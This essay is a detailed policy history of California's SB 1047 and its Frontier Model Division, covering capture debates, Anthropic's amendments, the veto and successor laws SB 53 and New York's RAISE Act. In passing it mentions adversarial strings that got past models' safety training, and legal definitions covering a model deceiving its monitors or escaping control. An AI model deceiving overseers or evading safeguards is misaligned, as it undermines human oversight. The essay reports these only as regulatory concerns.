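In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described one way to reconcile them. He noted that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they sold more on those days. In the same way, safety advocates might write strict rules out of conviction while large companies quietly accepted them because smaller rivals suffered more. The large companies would benefit only if the rules harmed them less than the loss of competition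 helped them. Such a bargain was at least possible under the February text, with its performance test and binding guidance. The cost floor then exempted most start-ups from the bill, which removed most of the large companies' potential gain.

The two predictions could also come true one after the other. The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions have a life cycle. A young commission is zealous and has the public's attention. Over the years the public loses interest, the regulated firms keep sending lawyers, and the commission adopts the firms' outlook. The Division might have begun with staff from the safety movement and become, fifteen years later, an office where people worked for a while before joining a large AI company.

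Some people could be cited as evidence of capture by either industry or ideologues. Christiano, like many other AI safety specialists, had worked for a leading developer and also feared AI. A critic who counts every former employee of a developer as industry influence and every worried researcher as an ideologue can find capture in almost any competent staff.

### Safeguards in the text

The summer text contained some protection against both kinds of control. No single official could appoint all five members of the Board, and the Senate had to confirm three of them. The Division had to publish anonymized summaries of developers' certificates and incident reports, so outsiders could have noticed if it ignored problems. Amendments that the Assembly Judiciary Committee considered on 2 July would have let the Division's employees report its violations of the act to the State Auditor, who is independent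 of the Governor and can keep their identities secret. The Attorney General and the courts handled enforcement, so controlling the Division would not have been enough to punish a rival or protect a friend.

California law also requires most state boards to meet in public, and the state's Political Reform Act bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances. But the act's rules make some allowance for members who are legally required to represent an industry, which might have covered the Board's industry member. The bill had no conflict-of-interest rule of its own to settle this, and it set no fixed terms for Board members.

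Q8 Empowering Change, a nonprofit that promotes inclusive AI, told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that it feared "conflicts of interest and collusion" within the Division. It wanted the bill to ban such conflicts and to forbid the same people from sitting on the boards of several regulated companies. It also asked for a private right of action, which would have let members of the public sue to enforce the act. That would have been a direct remedy for capture, since lawsuits could go ahead even if the Division and the Attorney General both favoured the industry. For most free-market critics it would have been worse than the Division, because it would have exposed developers to suits from the public. The July text left enforcement with the Attorney General and, for whistleblowers' claims, the Labor Commissioner.

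## August 2024: why the Division was removed

By July 2024 the bill required developers only to consider the Division's guidance, but the Division could still change the compute thresholds and would receive developers' filings. On 15 August, after a summer of open letters, an Assembly committee passed the bill without the Division. Most of the letters came from opponents of the bill, but the amendments most closely followed one from Anthropic, which wanted a law.

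### The letters of June and July

Opposition became well organised only after the Senate had passed the bill. In June the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from a group of free-market organisations, objected to the cost of "paying fees to fund the Frontier Model Division" and of implementing safety guidance from several sources. It also criticised the exemption for models certified as safe before training. The June amendments removed that exemption and the duty to implement guidance, but kept the fees.

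Y Combinator's letter became public on 21 June. More than 140 AI start-up founders had signed it, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), and it went to the chairs of the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees. The complaints quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) were about liability for other people's misuse, the penalty of perjury and the duty to be able to shut a model down, and none were about the Division.

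Andreessen Horowitz published its own open letter a few days later. The firm gave the Division more prominence in its introduction to a podcast interview with one of its partners, telling readers that the Division would oversee "the enforcement of the new laws". This was wrong because the Division could only advise the Attorney General.

Wiener (2024) answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that he had first asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023 and was still waiting for a detailed proposal from either firm. He defended the Division's new power over the compute threshold, which he said would let the law adapt as scientists learned more about the risks. He also wrote that only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

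The last part did not match the bill, which still allowed fines for breaking a safety rule even if no one had been hurt. Wiener's description was close to the bill that legislators produced six weeks later.

Some critics still saw the Division as the main danger. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the start-up Kentaurus AI, said in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". He added, correctly, that officials could raise or lower the threshold, though they would have needed a formal regulation to do so.

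### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic sent the kind of proposal Wiener had been asking for. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on a podcast that regulation like SB 1047 was premature. He said the industry should first agree on the contents of a "responsible scaling policy", which commits a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. By late July the company was willing to accept a law under certain conditions.

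The letter, signed by the company's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, went to Buffy Wicks, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In it, Anthropic (2024) argued that AI models would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm and that private companies had too little incentive to prevent it, a position most of the bill's free-market critics rejected. It therefore wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the principles that every frontier company should have a safety plan, that the public should know how the plans work, and that companies should have a reason to make them effective.

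Anthropic's case against the Division began with enforcement. The bill required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if no harm had occurred. Someone therefore had to decide in advance what an adequate protocol contained, and Anthropic argued that this made a new agency necessary. But nobody yet knew what it should contain, because best practice in AI safety was still a subject of original research.

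Anthropic thought there was a substantial risk that state agencies "will simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe, and it cited its own experience as evidence. Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting its scaling policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

It described the agencies' mandate as "broad yet vague" and pointed out that they had no first-hand experience developing frontier models. It added that many people reasonably worried that the Division would have very wide latitude and that its "opinions or political agenda" might lead it to harm start-ups and independent developers as well as the largest companies.

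Anthropic proposed instead to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Any company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

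After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. If a defect in the protocol had materially contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause it.

Under Anthropic's plan, no official would set or assess safety standards in advance, so the company asked the committee to delete the whole section that created the Division. Companies would publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the state. The only remaining job was adjusting the threshold for covered models, which Anthropic wanted to give to GovOps. GovOps would be able only to raise the threshold, after public notice and comment. It could therefore have reduced the number of companies under the law but never increased it, which would have ruled out the most obvious form of mission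 creep.

Anthropic's many smaller requests included dropping the pricing rules, the customer checks by operators of large computing clusters, and the references to perjury. It also wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, and an exemption for anyone who spent less on fine-tuning than $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $1 billion, that threshold would have been $100 million. Legislators later adopted only the flat $10 million.

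Anthropic promised to support the bill if the committee accepted every amendment. If the committee accepted only some, the company "may or may not" support it.

### How far Anthropic agreed with the free-market critics

Much of Anthropic's letter resembled the arguments of Ball and Hayek. The company argued that firms had specialised knowledge that officials lacked, that fixed rules would lock the industry into poor practices, and that a vague mandate invited abuse. Its argument for liability over inspection is the standard economic case for letting firms choose their own precautions. Anthropic also recommended the plan to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could ignore dangers they did not believe in, at their own peril.

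The disagreement was over who should be liable after a disaster. Ball had objected to holding developers responsible for other people's crimes and compared developers to Apple's founders. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. But Anthropic argued that developers can train an AI model to refuse to help, and therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

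This is a good answer to Ball as long as training works reasonably well. The gibberish strings that had got past several models' safety training weaken the answer but don't defeat it, because a duty of reasonable care does not require a company to succeed.

The requirement to publish protocols was another difference, and it suited Anthropic. Anthropic already had a public policy, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding start-up Magic, so the requirement would have added little to their work. The burden on newcomers would also have been small, because the requirement applied only to models costing over $100 million and each company could decide what to write. A suspicious critic could still call it another way of raising rivals' costs.

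Anthropic's argument overstated the need for a specialist agency to enforce rules before harm occurs. California's Attorney General sues businesses for unfair practices under broad statutes, which judges interpret. But without an agency, developers would have had to learn from lawsuits what counts as adequate protection against a bioweapon, and lawsuits are a poor way to learn that.

Liability after harm also needs a standard. Under Anthropic's plan, a court would have asked whether a developer's protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". The company expected such standards to emerge as developers published their plans and learned from experience. If they did not, a judge would have had to work them out after the catastrophe. The letter also did not address the usual weakness of liability, that a company cannot pay for damage far larger than its assets.

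### The committee's vote

Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The firm objected that the bill gave the Division "far too much unchecked discretion" over the thresholds and that nothing would stop it from extending its authority over start-ups (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm was right that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, but wrong that it contained no "requirements or guardrails", because the text listed factors the Division had to consider and required it to act by regulation.

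The firm also counted at least three existing models as over the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But it compared their total training compute with a limit that applied only to the compute used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered.

Ramaswamy argued more convincingly that official guidelines can matter without the force of law, because courts and regulators often use them as evidence of what is reasonable. He was discussing the bill's advisory committee on open-source AI, but the argument applied equally to the Division, whose guidance developers now had to consider but not follow. The letter listed the bill's faults but did not propose new wording for the sections on the Division.

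On 7 August the Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file. Eight days later it announced results for about 300 bills and stopped nearly a third of them, including three of Wiener's other bills. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File* (2024) lists SB 1047 as "Do pass as amended", with no explanation. The committee passed the bill 11 to 3, according to the bill history on FastDemocracy.

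Wiener's office and the bill's sponsors published summaries of the amendments before the new text entered the bill on 19 August. Several of the first reactions were therefore based on the summaries. Anthropic told reporters that it would review the wording when it became available.

The package met many of Anthropic's requests. It removed the Division, the penalty of perjury and the pricing rules, and required developers to publish redacted protocols. The quality of a protocol would now help determine whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Developers had to record the specific tests they would run before releasing a model, instead of before training it.

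Wiener said in a statement that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had asked for but addressed its "core concerns" and those of many others in the industry (Pluribus News, *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*). Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the customer checks at computing clusters. They also kept official guidance and an adjustable threshold, but moved responsibility for both to GovOps. The Board of Frontier Models remained and grew from five members to nine.

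In one respect, the amendments limited the state's enforcement powers more than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state penalise a developer that failed to publish a protocol or lied about it. Under the August package, according to Calvin, developers faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an order to prevent irreparable injury. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported more simply that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and credited that change to Anthropic.

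### Why legislators removed the Division

Calvin, writing for the sponsors, attributed the Division's removal to "feedback from stakeholders who worried about excessive institutional overhead". In his press release on the amendments, Wiener stressed that enforcement had always gone through the Attorney General's office, so the change streamlined the structure with little loss of accountability. Anthropic had argued beforehand that the Division would be unnecessary once the state stopped judging protocols in advance. The committee gave no reason. Other explanations come from reporters and academics, or are inferred from the circumstances.

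Wiener's point about the Attorney General was accurate, but it had been broadly true since February, when he put the Division in the bill. It therefore explains why he lost little by removing the Division, but not why he removed it in August. The Division would have advised the Attorney General and received developers' statements and incident reports, which developers could send to the Attorney General instead.

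Anthropic's explanation fits the timing better. Legislators limited pre-harm penalties and removed the Division in the same package, three weeks after Anthropic had argued that the two changes belonged together. With fewer fines available before harm occurred, the state had less need for an office to define compliance.

The explanation is still incomplete, because GovOps took over three of the Division's duties, which Calvin called the most important. One became stronger, since the Division would only have issued guidance for auditors, while GovOps was to write binding regulations. If legislators had fully accepted Anthropic's argument against official standards, they would have cut these duties too.

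The cost explanation is based on the committee's role and on the budget deficit of tens of billions of dollars that California had faced that year. Pluribus News judged that removing the Division would probably make the bill cheaper, "a key consideration given California's budget woes". On the same day, to try to reduce the cost of another AI bill, on algorithmic discrimination, legislators limited it to employment, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024). Calvin's phrase "institutional overhead" could also refer partly to money.

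Removing the Division would have saved only a modest amount, though, since the $9 million a year that officials had estimated in May also covered CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which the bill kept. Fees on developers would eventually have paid for the Division, so the state would mainly have saved the Division's start-up costs, and GovOps would have needed staff for its new duties. If the committee had cared only about the budget, CalCompute would have been a more obvious thing to cut.

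The remaining explanation is political. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Grose was an observer, but Wiener's own statement supports this, since he presented the amendments as a response to industry. Wicks said after the vote that many legislators wanted rules that would provide guardrails without stifling innovation.

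The removal of the perjury provision also supports this explanation. Wiener had spent weeks denying that the bill would send honest founders to prison, and he still said in his press release that opponents had misrepresented the provision, but he removed it anyway. He may have given up the Division for the same reason, to end an argument over something he thought harmless, though he never said so.

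There is little sign that the amendments won votes, if that was Wiener's aim. Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August. The amendments may have prevented larger losses, since opposition had grown all summer, but the vote counts cannot show that. On the day of the committee's vote, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill.

The amendments had their clearest effect on Anthropic. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Fortune (2024) reported that he was still wary of overly broad enforcement and expansive reporting requirements.

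The best-supported account is that Wiener accepted a detailed proposal from a company whose approval would help him, and that the proposal made the Division easier to give up. Legislators largely granted what the company proposed, and the company wanted companies to be liable for catastrophes. Cost was probably another reason, and the committee had a duty to consider it. The free-market critics contributed by making the Division controversial, but neither of the two investors that led the summer campaign offered the kind of wording Wiener had asked for.

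### How critics received the change

Chau argued in From the New World that the Division "was eliminated in name only", because legislators had renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. He conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", especially on criminal liability.

The Division and the Board of Frontier Models were separate bodies, however, and both appeared in the July text. Chau was right that much survived. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* called the loss of the new agency the biggest change, but noted that the bill still created a Board to issue guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits. A year later, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that SB 1047 would have created "a new state agency – the Board of Frontier Models".

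Chau also argued that Wiener had held the amendments back until August so that he could announce concessions when they would help the bill most. The legislative calendar is a simpler explanation, since Anthropic wrote on 23 July and the suspense hearing was the bill's last committee stage before the Assembly floor. Wiener had also accepted major amendments in the spring and in June, which does not fit a plan to save concessions for the end.

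Other opponents barely mentioned the Division. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee and one of the eight who had written to Newsom, said that the "problematic core concerns remain". Removing the Division addressed none of the concerns she listed, which were the weak evidence for the bill, liability for what others did with open models, arbitrary thresholds, and state involvement in federal matters.

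Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeared to be "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. His criticism was partly unfair, because the new $10 million threshold protected people who adapted open models on a small budget. Meta declined to discuss the amendments, but a week earlier its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

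Some groups that wanted regulation were disappointed that the bill was not stronger. Casey Mock of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, told Pluribus News that the bill's scope was too narrow and its accountability measures "too performative relative to the compliance burden". The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thought the bill's basic framework had survived, but noted that its liability provisions were looser and described the discrimination bill as "also defanged".

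Removing the Division did not end the fear of mission creep. A reader of Mowshowitz's August guide doubted that the new version would stop California from using the law for purposes unrelated to catastrophe. In the reader's scenario, Newsom sees a misleading AI-generated image online and calls the Attorney General to demand that the state shut down Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. This could happen without the Division if the governor and a prosecutor were willing to stretch the law. The August amendments made such a case harder to bring, since a fine now required harm or an imminent threat, and a misleading image would be hard to present as either under a law about mass casualties.

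## August and September 2024: the board and agency that took over its powers

Dean Ball agreed with Chau that the Division had survived its formal removal. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that it "still exists in all but name", and he still put it first among his three main criticisms of the bill. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a summary for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, described the same amendments as concentrating oversight in the Attorney General. Each account is partly right, because the amendments split the Division's powers among different bodies.

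### Where each power went

The table compares the 3 July text with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version both houses passed at the end of August.

| Power | The Division in July | The bill as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving certificates and incident reports | Received annual certificates, full protocols, audit reports and incident reports | Developers send statements of compliance, incident reports and redacted protocols and audit reports to the Attorney General | Moved to the Attorney General |
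| Advising on violations | Advised the Attorney General | No office has this duty | Dropped |
| Issuing guidance | Reviewed its guidance every two years; developers had to consider it | GovOps issues guidance every year; developers must consider it | Moved to GovOps, with the Board's approval |
| Setting compute thresholds | Set them by yearly regulation | GovOps sets them by yearly regulation | Moved to GovOps, with the Board's approval |
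| Setting audit rules | Issued optional guidance for auditors | GovOps issues binding regulations for auditors | Moved to GovOps, with the Board's approval, and strengthened |
| Charging fees | Charged developers enough to cover its costs | No fees | Dropped |

The bill dropped most of the Division's smaller duties. It no longer called for guidance on AI emergencies, a committee to advise the Governor on proclaiming them, or a committee on open-source AI. It replaced the model jury instructions with a list of factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

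The final bill would have required developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which the July text had them send privately to the Division. But it didn't require anyone to publish the anonymised incident reports and yearly summary of the certificates that the Division would have released under the July text.

Without fees, GovOps would have needed money from the state budget for its new work. That answered Ball's complaint about an office that "funds itself", but taxpayers would have paid for rules that applied to a few very rich companies.

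"In all but name" was an exaggeration. The surviving powers were those that shaped the rules, which explains Ball's reaction, but they went to an agency with no fee income and no right to see developers' filings.

### The nine-member Board

The Board of Frontier Models grew from five seats to nine. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of its choice.

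Under the bill, GovOps would have written the guidance and regulations, and the Board could only have approved or rejected them. Ball and Mowshowitz both described the Board as the body that would issue guidance. If the Board had rejected GovOps's first set of new thresholds, the figures in the bill would have stayed in force.

The final bill also added conflict-of-interest rules, which the July text had lacked. Members could not have a financial interest in any entity that the Board regulated, do work incompatible with their duties, or take instructions from anyone. On a natural reading, the first rule would have kept employees of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic out of the industry seat, since a salary is a financial interest. The seat would have gone to someone from a smaller company, or to a former employee who had sold their shares. This would have made the Board harder for large developers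 to capture, but it would also have excluded the people who knew most about current models.

Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* had criticized a "politically-controlled agency" without term limits. The final text limited members to eight consecutive years. It did less to limit political control, because members could be dismissed at any time by whoever appointed them. A Governor could have dismissed five of the nine, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against members taking instructions.

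The August text of the bill reserved one board seat for safety advocates, while the July text had reserved none. The change gave slightly more support to Chau's fear of control by "decels", but one member of nine could not have passed a proposal that the open-source, industry and other members opposed.

### Whether guidance could still bind developers

The duty to consider guidance was almost the same as in July. Ball nonetheless predicted that GovOps's guidelines would become "de facto rules". Mowshowitz wrote that there was no requirement to follow them and called "shall consider" a weak standard. He added that the clause meant guidance would count towards what was reasonable. Ball had the same mechanism in mind, but they differed over how strong it would be.

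Suppose GovOps recommends three outside testing teams, as in the earlier example, and Alder uses two because it is convinced that a third team, which would cost $2 million, would find nothing new. The final bill allows this, but if a catastrophe follows, a jury will hear that Alder ignored official advice.

Alder might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and the damages at $10 billion, and think that ignoring the advice makes a verdict against it 30 percentage points more likely. The expected cost of declining is then 0.001 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $3 million, so a company able to pay such damages would hire the third team even though it thinks the test useless. If Alder has only $1 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, so the expected cost falls to $300,000 and it declines. On these invented figures, Ball is right about Google but wrong about Alder. Advisory guidance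 has more force over companies with more to lose, so it would have had the least effect on the start-ups that critics wanted to protect.

A court would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care, in a case brought by the Attorney General or an injured person. One critic quoted in SC Media misunderstood this, asking who would evaluate reasonable care and suggesting "a government board". In the same article, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments "window dressing".

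### Amodei's letter and the audits

In a letter to Newsom dated 21 August (Anthropic, 2024), Dario Amodei described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. His support was tentative, and his first remaining concern was that some pre-harm enforcement had survived "in auditing and GovOps".

He reasoned that although GovOps's guidance on safety protocols was not binding, its rules for auditors were. Every covered developer had to hire an auditor to check compliance with all of the developer duties, including the vague duty to take "reasonable care". GovOps could therefore have influenced, through the auditors, what counted as reasonable before any harm occurred.

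GovOps might have required auditors to record each departure from official guidance and comment on the reasons. The auditor would then have reported that Alder used two teams instead of three, and Alder would have had to publish the report with only limited redactions. As Amodei noted, Alder would not have had to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But an investor or insurer might have asked about the finding, and a lawyer could have used it later.

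The regulations could cover only the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of auditing, so GovOps had no obvious authority to use them to set safety standards. Only auditors who broke the regulations intentionally or recklessly faced penalties. However, the final text brought the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026, while GovOps had until January 2027 to issue its rules, so auditors might have worked for a year with no official standard beyond "best practices".

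Amodei thought the arrangement would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but he worried about its ambiguous wording. He thought it could produce clear standards and a working market in audits if done well, but could pull audits away from the core safety questions if done badly.

In *California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* (2024), Jess Miers, a law professor who had worked for Chamber of Progress, made a similar argument from a free-market position. She expected audits to measure developers against whatever guidelines the state added after the bill became law, and she expected companies to avoid rigorous tests because every flaw they found might bring legal trouble. She overstated the first point when she wrote that developers had to change their protocols to resolve auditors' findings. The second problem is more serious, because a company that must keep and disclose its test results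 has some reason to test less, although a jury would probably hold a lack of testing against it.

Amodei's other main concern was that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm had occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". The July text let courts order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text authorised injunctions without those conditions. Calvin said the bar remained high because existing California law already reserved injunctions for wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury. The bar may be lower than he suggested. In a 1983 case about a county's zoning rules, the California Supreme Court held that when a law expressly allows the government to seek an injunction, and the government will probably win, courts should presume that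 the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption.

Amodei also shared some of the critics' fear of mission creep, and urged the state not to "commandeer" the bill's provisions for unrelated goals if Newsom signed it. Unlike most of the free-market critics, he was open to prescriptive regulation later. He thought it might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had settled on good practices, as it does for aircraft and cars. Ball also accepted that audits might be a good idea in the long run, but he wanted the federal government to run them.

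### Expertise and thresholds

Ball's warning that the Division would be "inexpertly staffed" applied at least as well to its successor, GovOps. GovOps is an umbrella agency whose departments handle matters such as state purchasing, personnel and taxes, and the bill gave it no staff positions or funding for AI. The July text required the Division to update its guidance using information from developers' certificates, but GovOps would have had to rely on redacted public documents unless the Attorney General chose to share more. Keeping the files from the people who wrote the guidance made abuse harder, but also made it more likely that they would lack relevant information.

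Mowshowitz regretted the Division's removal because he thought that the government badly needed people who understood frontier models and that the Division would have employed some. The Board's nine appointees would have brought a different kind of expertise, but their job was to approve documents, and they could not replace a staff that wrote them. Ball thought the Board's seat for a weapons expert proved that the work belonged with the federal government. Legislators had moved partway toward that view by requiring GovOps's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and NIST.

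GovOps inherited the power to change the thresholds, but the new $10 million floor limited that power for fine-tuned models. Mowshowitz argued that GovOps could in practice only raise the thresholds, because he expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the cost would fall that low only if chips rented for about 48 cents an hour, so GovOps might have had some room to lower the fine-tuning threshold for a few years.

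### The dispute over misinformation

Mowshowitz said the fear of inevitable overregulation was moot once the Division was removed from the bill, though he allowed that some worry about regulation growing over time is always justified. R Street's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, published the day after the veto, still described the bill as creating a "general-purpose regulatory bureaucracy". R Street preferred agencies that each deal with one subject, such as aviation or medicines, because their subject limits them. The successor agency, GovOps, had a narrower subject than R Street implied, since it could issue guidance only on preventing critical harms from covered models, but the definition of those harms ended with "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

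The reader of Mowshowitz's guide who had imagined Newsom trying to shut down Grok relied on that phrase. When defenders of the bill answered that courts would read the law as written, the reader predicted more specifically that, if the bill became law and stayed in force, the Board would issue guidance on "best practices" for misinformation, deceptive images or other subjects with no clear link to weapons or hacking. The reader expected companies to then censor their models out of caution, without any lawsuit. The reader offered to bet on the guidance, but nobody accepted. The reply was that the prediction was a much weaker claim, because non-binding advice on a subject is not the same as a judge holding a company liable for it.

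Anyone could have tested the reader's prediction fairly easily by checking GovOps's guidance for advice unrelated to critical harms. The bill would have required the agency to issue its first guidance by January 2027 and more every year. The two sides would first have needed to agree on borderline cases. For example, advice about faked voices would have supported the prediction if it concerned election videos, but not if it concerned a caller who imitates a manager to get into a water plant's computers.

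Researchers would have found it harder to establish whether such guidance changed what models said. They could have put the same political questions to covered models and to smaller models from the same companies, before and after publication, to see whether only the covered models became more cautious. Audit reports that cited the guidance would have been further evidence. Testing the defenders' claim would have required a case in which the state argued that ignoring advice on misinformation showed a lack of reasonable care.

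The bill's wording favoured the defenders on liability. The reader had a fair point about guidance, since an official can publish advice at the edge of a mandate at little risk. But the state's notice-and-comment rules cover any guideline that an agency uses as a general rule, and the Board would have had to approve the text. Those checks would probably have stopped advice on misinformation in the first years, when legislators and companies were watching closely, but it is less certain that they would have done so by the tenth annual edition.

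Ball's opposition did not depend on the form of the regulator. He wrote that if models became so dangerous that releasing them untested was irresponsible, something like the amended bill would be one of the lightest responses. He did not think models had become that dangerous, and he wanted evidence before he changed his mind.

### The vote and the veto

Legislators amended the bill once more on 22 August, according to FastDemocracy. After the final votes in both houses, it reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions the Board of Frontier Models once, when summarising the bill, and does not give the board as a reason for the veto.

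## 2025 and 2026: what later laws did about a regulator

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, another bill by Wiener on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. SB 53 did not create a regulator like the Division, but New York created one three months later. In 2026 a California bill proposed a seven-member AI commission. Legislators removed the commission from the bill in August, as they had removed the Division from SB 1047 two years earlier.

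The table shows who does the Division's work under each later law.

| Function | The Division, July 2024 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving developers' reports | The Division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No developer reports |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office can fine developers that fail to file | GovOps can remove auditors and refer cases to the Attorney General |
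| Changing the compute threshold | The Division, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Legislature, advised by the office | No threshold |
| Fees | Paid by developers | None | Paid by large developers | Paid by auditors |
| Approving auditors | None; guidance only | None | None | GovOps |

### SB 53 and the Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) is closer to Anthropic's 2024 proposal than to SB 1047. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects for the framework to address but lets the company decide what to do about each. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million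 for violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Under the formula in SB 1047's June 2024 text, Alder's first fine could have reached $15 million.

Anthropic had also wanted companies to share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in their safety plan contributed to it. SB 53 left that out. It avoided two of the free-market critics' main complaints by creating no new agency and imposing no liability for other people's misuse.

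The revenue test replaced SB 1047's cost floor. Suppose Alder earns $200 million a year and has used 2 × 10^26 operations in training. Because of that computing total, it must report critical safety incidents and publish a short notice with each new model, giving details such as its release date and intended uses, but it does not have to write a framework. A rival that spent $90 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations has the same light duties, though SB 1047 would have exempted that model.

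Developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, an existing agency best known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires. They have 15 days to report, the deadline Anthropic requested in 2024, but must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life. Every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs both kinds of report to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

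Public choice theory gives a reason to prefer this arrangement to the Division. Ball predicted that an office created to prevent rare catastrophes would have too little to do and would look for more. The Office of Emergency Services has plenty of other work, and it will probably receive few AI reports because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. But the office's staff may have little experience with AI systems, and they must review reports of incidents such as a model deceiving the people who monitor it.

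The definition of catastrophic risk also gives officials less room to expand their authority. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The definition has no equivalent to SB 1047's final item, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, and the reader of Mowshowitz's guide had based the prediction about misinformation on that phrase.

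### Who may change SB 53's definitions

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed this power and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. By January 2027, and every year after, the department must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. SB 1047's first draft would have placed the Division in the same department, but under SB 53 the department cannot change a threshold itself.

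In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, preferred SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047, largely because SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of technical requirements or approval before release. But it warned that a fixed compute threshold would go out of date, because algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. It also doubted whether the department, which it wrongly described as newly created, could persuade legislators to keep the law current.

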